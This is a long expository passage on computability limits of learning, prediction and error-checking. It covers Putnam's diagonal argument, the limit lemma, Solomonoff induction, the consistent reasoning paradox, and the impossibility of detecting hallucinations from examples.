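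Imamura describes the trade-off for yes-or-no questions using two sets, A and B, that have no question in common. The agent must answer yes to everything in A and no to everything in B, and may abstain on any other question. Some pairs of sets that programs can list are computably inseparable, which means that no program that always halts can do this.

A standard example shows why. Let A contain the programs that output 1 when run on their own text, and B those that output 0. Suppose that an always-halting program F meets the requirement. Write a program q that runs F on whatever program text it receives, outputs 0 if F answers yes, and outputs 1 if F answers no or abstains. Now run q on its own text:

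- If F answers yes about q, then q outputs 0 and belongs to B, so F's answer is wrong.
- If F answers no, then q outputs 1 and belongs to A, so F's answer is wrong.
- If F abstains, then q outputs 1 and belongs to A, so F has left out a question it had to answer.

Abstention spares F the false answer, but only by leaving a question with a definite answer unanswered.

Imamura's example uses a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's first theorem. Let A be the set of sentences the system proves and B the set it refutes. No program that always halts can answer yes on all of A and no on all of B, even if it is allowed to abstain on every sentence the system neither proves nor refutes. Such a program does exist for theories where a program can decide which sentences are provable, such as the arithmetic of addition alone.

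### A monitor that may run forever

If the program doesn't have to halt, it can cover both sets. It searches through all proofs in the formal system until it finds one that proves or refutes the sentence, then answers accordingly. It answers correctly on every sentence the system proves or refutes, and runs forever on the rest. Someone waiting for an answer can't tell whether the search will end.

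We could set a time limit after which the program answers "I don't know". The program would then always halt, so it would have to leave some provable or refutable sentences unanswered. A longer limit would settle any one of these, but no program can compute a long enough limit for every sentence it might be given.

Allowing a learner to run forever also has limits. Imamura shows that even programs that may run forever fail on some harder pairs of sets, whose members a program could list only if it had the answers to all halting questions. For sequence prediction, Podnieks's 1974 theorem already covers learners that sometimes never answer.

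### The consistent reasoning paradox

People expect the same answer to a question however they phrase it. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) study how this expectation affects a program with unlimited time and memory that accepts questions of any length. In one example, a patient receives two treatments, at dosage rates a₁ and a₂ per second, and needs a total dose of 1. The question is how long each treatment should last to minimize the total time. If one rate is higher, the patient should receive only that treatment. If the rates are equal, every split takes the same time, so the question has many right answers.

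A question may specify each rate by a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. Many programs describe the same number. One might print 1 at every step, while another prints 1 − 10⁻ⁿ at step n. Two sentences are equivalent if they describe the same problem, and an AI reasons consistently if it answers equivalent sentences correctly. Bastounis and colleagues prove that some collections of simple problems have both of these properties:

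1. For any family with exactly one sentence per problem, some AI answers every sentence in the family correctly.
2. Any AI that always answers, and accepts all the equivalent sentences, gives infinitely many wrong answers.

The dosage example shows how both can hold. Suppose the two rates are equal in only one problem of the collection. If only one sentence described that problem, the AI could store an answer to it and, for every other sentence, compute both rates more and more precisely until they differ. But infinitely many sentences describe it. On one that it has not stored, the AI would go on comparing forever, and an AI that always answers has to stop at some point.

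A simplified version of the diagonal construction uses this. The programs for the two rates contain the AI's code and simulate it on the sentence in which they occur. Both print 1/2 while the simulation runs. Once the AI recommends a split, one program shifts its rate slightly, making a different split the single best one. The shift is small enough to be consistent with all the approximations printed so far.

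According to Bastounis and colleagues, the failing sentence needs to be only about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code if the programs are written in MATLAB. They add that only the part of the code that handles arithmetic is needed. But a user is unlikely to ask such a question by accident, and the theorem gives no error rate for ordinary rephrasings.

They also show that a separate checker program can't reliably catch the errors. Deciding whether the AI's answer is right is strictly harder than solving the original problems, and no program can do it even when given a correct solution to each problem. The reason is the equal-rates case. If the supplied solution differs from the AI's, the checker still has to find out whether the problem has more than one solution.

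Tossing coins doesn't help the checker. If a randomised checker were right with probability above one half on every input, a deterministic program could do the same job by going through the possible coin tosses until outcomes with more than half of the total probability gave the same verdict. That verdict would always be right. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use a similar conversion for programs that approve or reject an AI system's changes to itself.

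For the same collection of problems, Bastounis and colleagues construct an AI that is allowed to give up. It takes a sentence and a number of minutes M, and within that time it either gives a correct answer with a proof or answers "I don't know". If M is large enough, the AI answers any problem that has exactly one solution, but for the problem with several solutions it answers "I don't know" however large M is. The time limit is necessary because no program that always halts can work out which sentences the AI would eventually answer.

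Bastounis and colleagues present the paradox as an unavoidable drawback of human-like intelligence, but their theorem is about programs and does not show that people can answer all the equivalent sentences. They write that people deal with the paradox by saying "I don't know", so the paradox gives no reason to think that people can do something here that programs cannot.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from abstention in practical systems. Practical systems decline to answer when their estimated confidence falls below a threshold, and that estimate can be wrong, whereas the AI in the theorem answers only when it has a proof. Ravikumar also notes that current language models do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

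He argues that test scoring leads models to answer when they should decline. On a four-option test that gives no credit for declining and no penalty for errors, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. He proposes counting correct, wrong and declined answers separately, which would change what developers optimise for, regardless of the limits of computability.

### Detecting errors from examples

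A monitor may also have to learn what counts as an error. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) analyse this task in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They start from a list of possible worlds, each of which is a set of true statements. One of them, K, is the actual world, but the detector doesn't know which. It sees the statements in K one at a time, in any order, and each appears eventually. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given world on the list, or to the set G of statements that a language model produces. After each statement it sees, the detector guesses whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

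They prove that a detector can succeed in every world on the list exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples. Each ability yields the other:

- From identification to detection: take the learner's current guess at K and search more and more of the possible statements for one that is in G but not in the guess.
- From detection to identification: treat each possible world on the list as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any world that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out any that contains a false one. Choose the first world that passes both tests.

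Suppose that in world n the true statements are the numbers from 1 to n, and that in one further world every number is true. Let G contain all numbers. We show the detector 1, 2, 3 and so on until it guesses that G contains nothing false, which it must eventually do because every number may be true. We then repeat the last number until the detector guesses that G contains something false, which it must do because there may be no further truths. Then we continue with new numbers, repeating both steps forever. Every number eventually appears, so G contains nothing false, yet the detector changes its guess infinitely often.

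This argument by Karbasi and colleagues places no limit on the detector's computing power and doesn't require it to be computable. The detector lacks information, so their theorem concerns a different obstacle from Putnam's.

One of the paper's examples of an impossible case is mistaken. In that example, the true statements of world n are the multiples of n. The greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far eventually equals n and then never changes, so a learner can identify the world and, by the paper's theorem, a detector can succeed.

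The result changes if the examples include labelled errors. Suppose that every possible statement eventually appears, marked true or false. The detector then reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement in G marked false, and until then reports none. This works for every list of worlds, because if G contains a falsehood, its label arrives after finitely many steps. A report of a hallucination is final, but the next label could always overturn a report that there are none.

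Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The theorem does show why labelled errors are valuable, since they supply facts that true examples leave out. But it assumes that someone eventually labels every statement correctly, while human raters label a small sample and make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong.

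An agent that checks its answers against each other gets much weaker feedback than one given correct labels. If it has answered yes both to a statement and to its negation, it knows that one answer is wrong but not which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from pairs in which exactly one member is true and the learner is not told which. A hypothesis and its exact opposite fit the same pairs, so no number of pairs can distinguish them. With correct data, learners can identify fewer collections of hypotheses from such pairs than from true examples alone. By contrast, Gold proved that a learner can identify the right hypothesis from any list when every example carries a correct label.

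## Does the freedom to revise answers help?

Revision helps with some questions that no ordinary program can decide. For example, a program that can revise its answers can eventually answer every halting question correctly. It still can't predict every computable sequence, because each prediction has to be right when the next digit arrives.

### Trial and error

Gold and Putnam both described such programs in March 1965, in the same issue of a logic journal. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered programs that produce an endless sequence of guesses for each question. Such a program solves a question in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the ordinary decision procedure by letting it change its answer any finite number of times and by not requiring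 any signal that it has finished.

The halting problem is the standard example. Given a program p and an input x, a procedure can first answer "does not halt", then run p on x step by step and switch to "halts" if p stops. The answer changes at most once, and it is eventually right for every p and x. But if p stops after a million steps, the answers until then are the same as for a program that runs forever. Putnam wrote that even when the procedure has reached the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

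*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, by Chien-Ping Lu, explains why an agent also cannot work out how long to wait. If a program could compute, for every p and x, a moment at which the current answer is correct, we could decide halting by running the procedure until that moment and reading off the answer. The argument covers any rule of thumb that always makes the agent stop eventually, such as waiting until the answer has stayed the same for a thousand steps.

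### The limit lemma

The limit lemma says exactly which yes-or-no questions revision can settle. They are the questions that an ordinary program could decide if it had a halting oracle, an imagined source of correct answers to all halting questions. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose a program settles a question in the limit. With the oracle, we can take its current guess and ask whether a search for a later change of guess would ever halt. If so, we move on to that change and ask again. There are only finitely many changes, so the oracle eventually answers no, and the current guess is final.
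- Suppose a program decides a question with the oracle. Without the oracle, we can run it for t steps and treat a program as halting only if it halts within t steps. We then repeat this with larger and larger t. The original program consults the oracle only finitely often before answering, so once t is large enough all the substitute replies are correct and the output stops changing.

Putnam also asked what a program can settle if it may change its answer at most k times, for some fixed k. One change is enough to settle whether a given program halts, or whether a formal system is consistent, where the first answer is "consistent" and changes only if a contradiction turns up. Two changes are enough to settle whether a given program halts on input 0 but not on input 1. A fixed number of changes is enough exactly for questions that combine finitely many questions of the halting type using "and",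 "or" and "not". Some other problems can be settled with finitely many changes on each input, but no single limit holds for all inputs. One example is finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. We can start with the length of a program that contains the whole text and lower the answer each time a shorter program turns out to print it.

Even unlimited revision is not enough to answer some questions, such as whether a program halts on every input. Suppose a program G answered this correctly in the limit for every program. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program q that uses its own text. On input n, q runs through G's successive answers about q, starting with the nth, and halts if it finds the answer "does not always halt".

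- If G settles on "does not always halt", q finds that guess whatever n is, so q halts on every input.
- If G settles on "always halts", q finds no such guess once n is large enough, so it runs forever on those inputs.

G is wrong in both cases. This is the diagonal argument applied to programs that revise their answers.

Two nested limits would settle the question. Each guess in an outer sequence would be the limit of an inner sequence. Lu shows that every further nested limit extends what can be settled, but warns against confusing these limits with layers in an agent's design, which still form one program, as stacked monitors do.

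### A prediction has a deadline

Suppose a learner may revise its prediction of the next digit until that digit arrives. If a program determines when the digit arrives, the prediction that stands at that moment is also the output of a program, so the world can compute it and produce the opposite, as in Putnam's 1963 theorem. The learner can correct its answer by reading the digit after it arrives, but that correction doesn't help it predict the next one.

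The result would change if each digit were revealed only after the learner's prediction had stopped changing. By the limit lemma, a program that revises its predictions could then match any learner with a halting oracle, and some such learners make only finitely many mistakes on each computable sequence. But no program can determine when to reveal the digits. If one could, combining it with the revising program would give a computable learner that makes only finitely many mistakes on each computable sequence, which Putnam's theorem rules out.

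In Gold's 1967 task, a learner sees a sequence one digit at a time and must name a program that generates it. The learner can revise its answer any number of times, as long as it eventually settles on a correct one. Even so, no computable learner succeeds on every computable sequence. A learner with a halting oracle can do so by naming, after each digit, the lowest-numbered program that outputs all the digits seen so far, using the oracle to skip programs that run forever.

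An ordinary learner could try to do the same by running each program for a limited time and revising its verdict later. Its verdict on any one program and digit would eventually be right. But the learner needs a new verdict for each new digit, and a correct but slow program may seem stuck on the latest digit every time, so the learner keeps dropping it and returning to it.

Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues show in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability* that if a learner consults the halting oracle only finitely often on each sequence, a computable learner can do equally well by guessing the oracle's replies and revising those guesses. A learner that uses this oracle to identify every computable function must therefore consult it infinitely often on some of them.

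A computable learner can do better if we relax the task. According to Fortnow and colleagues, Leo Harrington proved that there is a single computable learner that, on every computable sequence, eventually names only programs that are right about all but finitely many digits, though it may go on naming different programs forever. Each of these programs contains the data seen so far and a copy of the oracle method. To compute digit s, the program approximates the oracle by running programs for s steps. For large s, the approximation is good enough to pick out the right program.

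This doesn't solve the prediction problem, because the exceptions can include the next digit. If, on every computable sequence, the named programs gave correct next digits from some point on, they could be used to build a learner that Podnieks's 1974 theorem rules out. So on some computable sequence, the programs named infinitely often give the wrong next digit or no digit at all, even though they are correct about digits far enough ahead.

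### A learner with an oracle has its own bad world

A learner with a halting oracle can predict every computable sequence with finitely many mistakes. It uses the oracle to skip programs that would run forever, and predicts from the first program on the list that outputs all the digits so far and a next digit. Some program always fits, and each mistake permanently rules one out, as with the learner that predicts from a table of sequences. If program number 50 produces the sequence, the learner makes at most 50 mistakes.

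In the relativized diagonal argument, a program with the same halting oracle as this learner runs the learner and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The learner is therefore wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence. No ordinary program can compute this sequence, because the learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any ordinary computable sequence.

We could give the learner a stronger oracle that answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle. The learner could then learn the sequence it had failed on, but the same construction with the stronger oracle would produce another sequence it can't learn. An oracle therefore lets a learner escape Putnam's theorem only if the world can't use the same oracle.

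One imaginary machine that Ord and Kieu discuss, the accelerating Turing machine, takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over the next, and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps within one second. It can run a program and mark a square if the program halts. An operator who looks at the square after one second in effect sees the final answer of the revising procedure for halting. A computer that could consult such machines would decide every ordinary halting question, but not which programs halt when they can consult the machines too.

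### Which oracles are enough?

Adleman and Blum (1991) proved in *Inductive inference and unsolvability* that a learner can identify every computable function with an oracle strictly weaker than the halting oracle. They also showed that the oracles that suffice are exactly those logicians call high. An oracle is high if a program that consults it can settle, after finitely many revisions, whether any given program halts on every input. Revision alone can't settle this question, as the program q showed.

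By a theorem of Donald Martin, an oracle is high exactly when it lets a program compute a function h that eventually exceeds every computable function. This explains why such an oracle is enough. The learner can use h as a time limit:

1. List all pairs of a program e and a number c.
2. Test each pair by running e on every input x seen so far, for h(x) or c steps, whichever is more.
3. Name the program in the first pair on the list that gives every observed value in time.

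The running time of a correct program is a computable function, so h exceeds it on all but finitely many inputs. A large enough c allows enough time on those remaining inputs, so some pair passes every test. The learner permanently rejects any earlier pair that fails a test. It therefore settles on the first pair that never fails, and that pair's program is correct on every input. Without h, the learner has no time limit that is eventually long enough for every correct program.

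Fortnow and colleagues prove that no oracle lets a learner identify every computable function if the learner may ask it only a fixed number of questions, m. There are at most 2ᵐ possible series of yes-or-no replies, so a team of 2ᵐ computable learners could try them all, and no finite team of computable learners covers every computable function. Fortnow and colleagues also describe uncomputable oracles that don't let a learner identify any collection of functions it couldn't identify without them. An agent with access to something uncomputable could therefore be no better at this task than a program.

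### Reasoners that retract their axioms

The axioms of a formal system never change, but mathematicians sometimes withdraw an assumption. In the 1970s the logicians Robert Jeroslow and Roberto Magari independently built models of reasoning that allow this.

Godziszewski sets out Jeroslow's version in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*. In an experimental logic, a program determines which justifications the reasoner accepts for which sentences at each time. A sentence is recurring if the reasoner accepts it at infinitely many times, and stable if, from some time on, the reasoner always accepts it for the same justification. The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable, which excludes sentences that the reasoner keeps accepting and dropping forever. The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the limit-computable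 sets.

Jeroslow proved an incompleteness theorem for these reasoners. If a consistent, convergent experimental logic has theorems that include Peano arithmetic (the standard axiom system for the natural numbers) and all their own logical consequences, then some true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for each number, is not among its theorems. Sentences such as "program p never halts on input x" have this form.

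A reviser can keep a list of answers that is eventually right about each halting question, but it can't also settle on everything that follows logically from those answers. Suppose that a reasoner's final theorems are all true and include every true sentence of the form "p never halts on x". If p runs forever on some input, then "p does not halt on every input" follows logically, so it is also a theorem. If p does halt on every input, that sentence is false and is not a theorem. By watching whether the reasoner settles on accepting the sentence, we could find out in the limit whether p halts on every input, which is impossible.

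Godziszewski concludes that the undecidable sentences of arithmetic are not learnable by such methods, and offers this as an explanation of why people find them hard. His proof shows only that such methods cannot learn the set of everything that follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic together with the universal sentences of the above form that it neither proves nor refutes. A program can learn which universal sentences these are with at most one change of mind each, by answering "undecidable" until it finds a proof or a refutation. His explanation also assumes that the human mind computes only what programs can compute.

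Magari's dialectical systems propose statements in a fixed order and derive consequences step by step. If a system has accepted a₀, a₁ and a₂ and then derives a contradiction from a₀ and a₁, it rejects a₁, the later of the two, sets a₂ aside, and then proposes a₂ again. The order therefore determines which statement survives. The system's final theses are the statements it accepts from some point on.

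Later versions let the reasoner repair a statement instead of discarding it. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) introduced systems that can do both, with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematical practice in mind. In *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) give the example of a reasoner who believes "all prime numbers are odd", meets the counterexample 2, and replaces the statement with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". They prove that systems that can both discard and replace statements reach some final sets of beliefs that systems that can only replace them cannot. Systems that can only discard statements are weaker than both.

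A system that repairs its beliefs might keep replacing one statement forever and never settle any that come after it. If it does settle, its final beliefs are limit-computable, however it handles contradictions and counterexamples. The system cannot certify at any finite stage that its current beliefs are consistent.

These systems can eventually settle every sentence of arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's first theorem rules out for formal systems. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018) show in *Trial and Error Mathematics* that when the rules of deduction include classical logic, a consistent system's final theses form a completion of a theory, meaning a consistent set that contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Starting from Peano arithmetic, the reasoner can go through all sentences and keep each one unless it leads to a contradiction.

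The reasoner's beliefs can be complete and still include false ones. By Jeroslow's theorem, a limit-computable completion of Peano arithmetic leaves out some true sentence of the form "every number has property P". Because the completion is complete, it contains the negation, so the reasoner settles on the false belief that some number lacks P. The reasoner can check 0, 1, 2 and so on forever without finding such a number, but the belief never leads to a contradiction, so the reasoner never has cause to retract it.

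### Knowing when learning is complete

An agent that learns from a teacher faces a practical version of the missing signal: when can it stop asking? Lu studies an agent that queries a teacher who always answers correctly. In one example the inputs are whole numbers, and the unknown rule depends only on their last three binary digits. The rule picks out some of these digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are eight such rules. Suppose the agent queries 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit:

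| Input | Last three binary digits | Rule using the last two digits | Rule using only the first of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The third query, 6, gave no new information. In binary, 6 has a 1 exactly where 3 and 5 differ, so for every rule the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6. Querying 1 instead would have determined the answers for all numbers. The agent can recognise that it has finished here because it knows the form of the rule in advance. In Lu's protocol, it may even rewrite its method of choosing queries, as long as a fixed check rejects uninformative ones.

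A completion test is a finite list of inputs such that, if the candidates agree on all of them, they agree everywhere. No general procedure can supply one for arbitrary rules, even when there are only two candidates and both always halt. Let the first candidate always output 0. Let the second output 1 on input t if a given program p halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise. Given a completion test for this pair, we could run the second candidate on the listed inputs. A 1 would show that p halts, and all 0s would show that it never does. A procedure that produced these tests would therefore decide halting. If the two candidates are guaranteed to differ, the agent can find a test by searching until it reaches an input on which they disagree.

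Lu also ran an experiment with rules like those in the example, on inputs of 8, 12 or 16 binary digits. In the most revealing condition, nine inputs in ten came from a smaller, frequent family and the rest from the full range. The aim was to stop consulting the teacher with an error rate, or risk, of at most 2%. These are the results of three of the stopping rules over 600 trials:

| Stopping rule | Trials in which the agent stopped | Stopped with risk above 2% | Average number of labelled inputs |
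|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions on 128 inputs stay the same at two checks in a row | 599 | 193 | 27 |
| No errors on 252 fresh labelled inputs | 528 | 0 | 1,033 |
| Agent queries a complete set of inputs supplied in advance | 600 | 0 | 12 |

The first rule failed when the agent had learned the frequent family but not the full rule. The agent's predictions rarely changed, yet it was wrong on half of the remaining tenth of inputs, a risk of 5%. When only one input in a hundred came from the full range, the same mistake produced a risk of 0.5%, within the target, and the first rule left excessive risk in only 4 of 600 trials. It did equally well when all inputs came from the full range, where any wrong rule errs half the time.

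These were small artificial tasks with a perfect teacher, so the figure of 193 in 600 is weak evidence of how often real systems stop too early. The experiment does show that stable predictions can be poor evidence of correctness when the inputs that would expose an error are rare. The method in the table that used the fewest queries was also exactly right every time, but it had to be given a sufficient set of queries in advance.

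## Does open-ended learning with new hypotheses help?

Putnam thought his theorem counted against Carnap's learning machines but not against scientists, because scientists invent hypotheses. A learner that keeps receiving new hypotheses can learn any computable pattern that someone proposes to it. But if a program proposes the hypotheses, that program and the learner together form one computable learner, which also has a world where it fails. If the hypotheses come from outside, the learner's success depends on whether the source supplies the right one.

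### Putnam's hypothetico-deductive method

The method keeps a list of hypotheses in the order in which people propose them. Before each observation, it predicts from the first hypothesis on the list that agrees with all the data so far. Suppose the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red and the others are not, as in Putnam's example, and people propose three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Proposed | First wrong at |
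|---|---|---|
| No position is red | at the start | position 2 |
| Position 2 and all odd positions from 3 on are red | after position 2 | position 9 |
| Exactly the prime positions are red | after position 100 | never |

The method makes mistakes at positions 2 and 9. From position 10 to position 100 it has no hypothesis left to predict from. Then someone proposes the primes as a hypothesis, and the method makes no more mistakes. In general, once the true hypothesis is on the list, each hypothesis ahead of it can cause at most one more mistake.

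Sterkenburg states that the method is guaranteed to eventually accept and keep any true computable hypothesis, provided someone proposes it. If nobody thinks of the primes, the method never predicts them. Putnam had asked more of Carnap's machines, which had to find every computable pattern from the observations alone.

Putnam wanted the method to depend on proposed hypotheses because he thought prediction needs theories. If Carnap's programme succeeded, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He also acknowledged that the method needs this dependence because any method whose next prediction depends only on past observations either is uncomputable or misses some law.

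### Architectures and specific methods

Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that Putnam's method is an architecture, meaning a recipe that becomes a method once we add a particular stream of hypotheses. The architecture is universal in the sense that every computable pattern can be learned by some computable method built from it, although no single computable method built from it learns them all. They doubted that this rescued Putnam, who would have to endorse the architecture while calling every method built from it inadequate.

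Sterkenburg adds that Bayesian prediction is in the same position. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a positive weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. For any computable pattern, we can put the right hypothesis on the list, and the predictor will converge on it. So the Bayesian architecture is universal too, but no computable method built from it learns every such pattern. Putnam compared an architecture that receives hypotheses from outside with specific Bayesian methods that do not. His contrast disappears if both or neither may receive them.

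One remaining practical difference is that Putnam's method can add a hypothesis to the end of its list at any time. A Bayesian who first hears of a hypothesis at step 100 has to find some weight for it, perhaps from a reserve kept for ideas nobody has had yet. A program can do this too, so the difference doesn't affect the theorem.

### Where the hypotheses come from

The first case is a program that invents hypotheses, which it might do by mutating old ones, combining them, or searching for analogies in the data. If every hypothesis it proposes gives a prediction at every step, and the learning method always has one to use, then the program and the method together form a computable learner, which has a bad sequence. The program never proposes the hypothesis that describes this sequence, because the method would then settle on it and stop making mistakes.

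If a learner tried to close the gap by proposing every program in turn, it would get stuck on programs that run forever. A time limit would prevent this, but the learner could then discard a correct hypothesis for being slow.

A learner can even write down the hypothesis "run this learner and do the opposite", which describes its own bad sequence. But it can't compute that hypothesis's prediction in time, because each simulation would contain another, as with a monitor that simulates itself.

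The theorem doesn't apply to a learner whose hypotheses come from a source that no program can reproduce. A stream containing every hypothesis that always gives a prediction, and no others, would let Putnam's method learn every computable sequence. Such a stream exists mathematically, but no program can produce it. But an uncomputable source isn't necessarily useful. A stream could propose only "always 0" and "always 1", in an order that no program can compute. The method could learn only those two sequences from it, and a short program could have supplied both hypotheses.

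Putnam's outside source was the inventiveness of scientists. Sterkenburg asks whether that process is uncomputable and how anyone would know. Even if it is uncomputable, a guarantee would also require scientists to eventually propose the true hypothesis in every computable world.

### Including every hypothesis at once

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed in 1964 a way to do without the stream of proposals. His predictor considers all computable hypotheses from the start. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to the string of digits x, and let w(i) be its weight. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The mixture is

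ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + ...

Its probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

A mixture of three hypotheses shows how this works. Give a fair coin a weight of 1/2, the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... a weight of 1/4, and the sequence of all zeros a weight of 1/4. If the digits alternate, the mixture predicts as follows:

| Digits so far | Next digit | Probability the mixture gave to it |
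|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 9/10 |

The mixture's total log loss is 1.83 bits, compared with 4.91 bits for Laplace's rule on the same digits. The mixture's loss stays below 2 bits, or −log₂(1/4), however long the sequence continues.

The same bound holds for any mixture. Since ξ(x) includes the term w(i)μᵢ(x), it is at least that large. The regret relative to hypothesis i is log₂(μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)), so it is at most −log₂ w(i). The bound holds on every string of digits, however long, including strings no program generates.

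Suppose a computable sequence has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in Solomonoff's mixture. The hypothesis that predicts it with certainty has no loss, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit on each digit to which it gives a probability of one half or less, so there are at most 20 such digits in the whole infinite sequence. This bound depends on the weights. One common choice gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so the mixture could lose a million bits while learning a pattern that takes that many bits to describe.

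The mixture over all computable hypotheses converges on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's theorem no program can compute it. Solomonoff also noted that it is not computable. As with Putnam's method, the difficulty is that a program can't list all the hypotheses that always give probabilities without including programs that get stuck.

Around 1970 Leonid Levin found a class of hypotheses that a program can list, by allowing programs that may get stuck. For example, a program that prints 1, 0 and then runs forever without printing anything more gives probability 1 to the string 1, 0, but probability 0 to both 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1. The probabilities of a string's two continuations may therefore add up to less than the probability of the string itself. A mixture ξ of all such hypotheses belongs to the same class. A program can approximate ξ(x) from below, because running more programs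 for longer can only add to the total. As with the move from total to partial functions, the class now contains a universal member.

Sterkenburg argues that the diagonal argument applies again when we ask for predictions. The predicted probability that 1 follows x is the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x), and the estimates of both numbers can rise as the computation continues. If the estimates are 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio is 0.5. If the second later rises to 0.40 while the first stays the same, the ratio drops to 0.25. So the ratio of the current estimates is not a lower bound on the prediction.

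No cleverer method of approximating the mixture from below exists. If one did, the mixture would meet Putnam's second condition, and his sequence of 1s broken by single 0s would defeat it.

The predictions are still limit-computable, but each one must be made by a deadline. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop improving the estimate, the result is a computable predictor and no longer universal. If no program can make that decision, the predictor isn't within practical reach after all. Accepting all limit-computable predictors and looking for the best one also fails, because for each one, the relativized diagonal argument gives a limit-computable sequence that defeats it.

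Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, which is right if a method's predictions must be computable. A program can still compute a mixture over any list of predictors that a program can produce. The mixture's regret relative to predictor i is at most −log₂ w(i), where w(i) is the predictor's initial weight in the mixture. However, no such list includes every computable predictor.

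The result changes when programs can query a reflective oracle. Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on learning among several agents, explains that either definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle therefore answers by tossing a fair coin. This makes the program's output a fair coin toss too, so a forecast of one half is correct.

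*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses this idea to define a mixture that gives weight even to hypotheses computed from the mixture's own forecasts. A world built to contradict the forecast can no longer get a definite forecast. The mixture must still cover all computable worlds, so no program can compute it.

### Probabilities for sentences

Scientists often state hypotheses as general sentences, not as programs that output digits. Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities were accessible to the people using it. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study whether a logic can meet both requirements when its language includes arithmetic.

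They start from axioms that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. The axioms give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. They also require the probability that some number has property P to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. No formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that obeys these axioms, because "has probability 1" would then define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. Such a function is therefore much further from being computable than the halting problem, which a formula of arithmetic can define.

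Mercier and colleagues then weaken the axioms so that only the theorems of Peano arithmetic must have probability 1. Limit-computable functions can meet this requirement. One such function assigns probability 1 to every sentence in a limit-computable completion of Peano arithmetic, like those that trial-and-error reasoners reach, and 0 to all other sentences. Averaging several such functions that disagree about empirical facts gives probabilities that change with the evidence.

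No computable function meets even the weaker axioms. Given one, a program could go through the sentences, choosing each one or its negation so that everything chosen so far had positive joint probability. The chosen sentences would form a computable completion of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. Approximating the probabilities from below doesn't help. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to exactly 1, so lower bounds on one give upper bounds on the other, and together these would make the function computable. Levin's hypotheses avoid this because their probabilities may add up to less than 1.

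Mercier and colleagues reject the limit-computable functions as too inaccessible, since we never know how close an estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. They argue that for finite beings, a near miss here is no better than a distant one. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, they note, but usually know how fast their estimates converge.

Their theorem applies to an agent that is certain of every theorem of arithmetic as soon as it has any beliefs. Laplace's rule doesn't require this certainty, so it gives computable probabilities to digits. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, for instance that an agent can conclude B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. An agent could then learn logical facts over time, and its probabilities might be computable.

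### Tools, retrieval and teachers

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering, a step called retrieval. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) models this by giving Solomonoff's programs a second input, such as a downloaded snapshot of all available data. The paper calls this input an oracle, but a finite snapshot doesn't let a program compute anything new, since the program could contain the same data.

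Open-ended learning can greatly reduce the bound on regret. Suppose a hypothesis takes 10,000 bits to write from scratch but only 100 bits when the program can copy the rest from the snapshot. If an n-bit hypothesis gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, the bound falls from about 10,000 bits to about 100.

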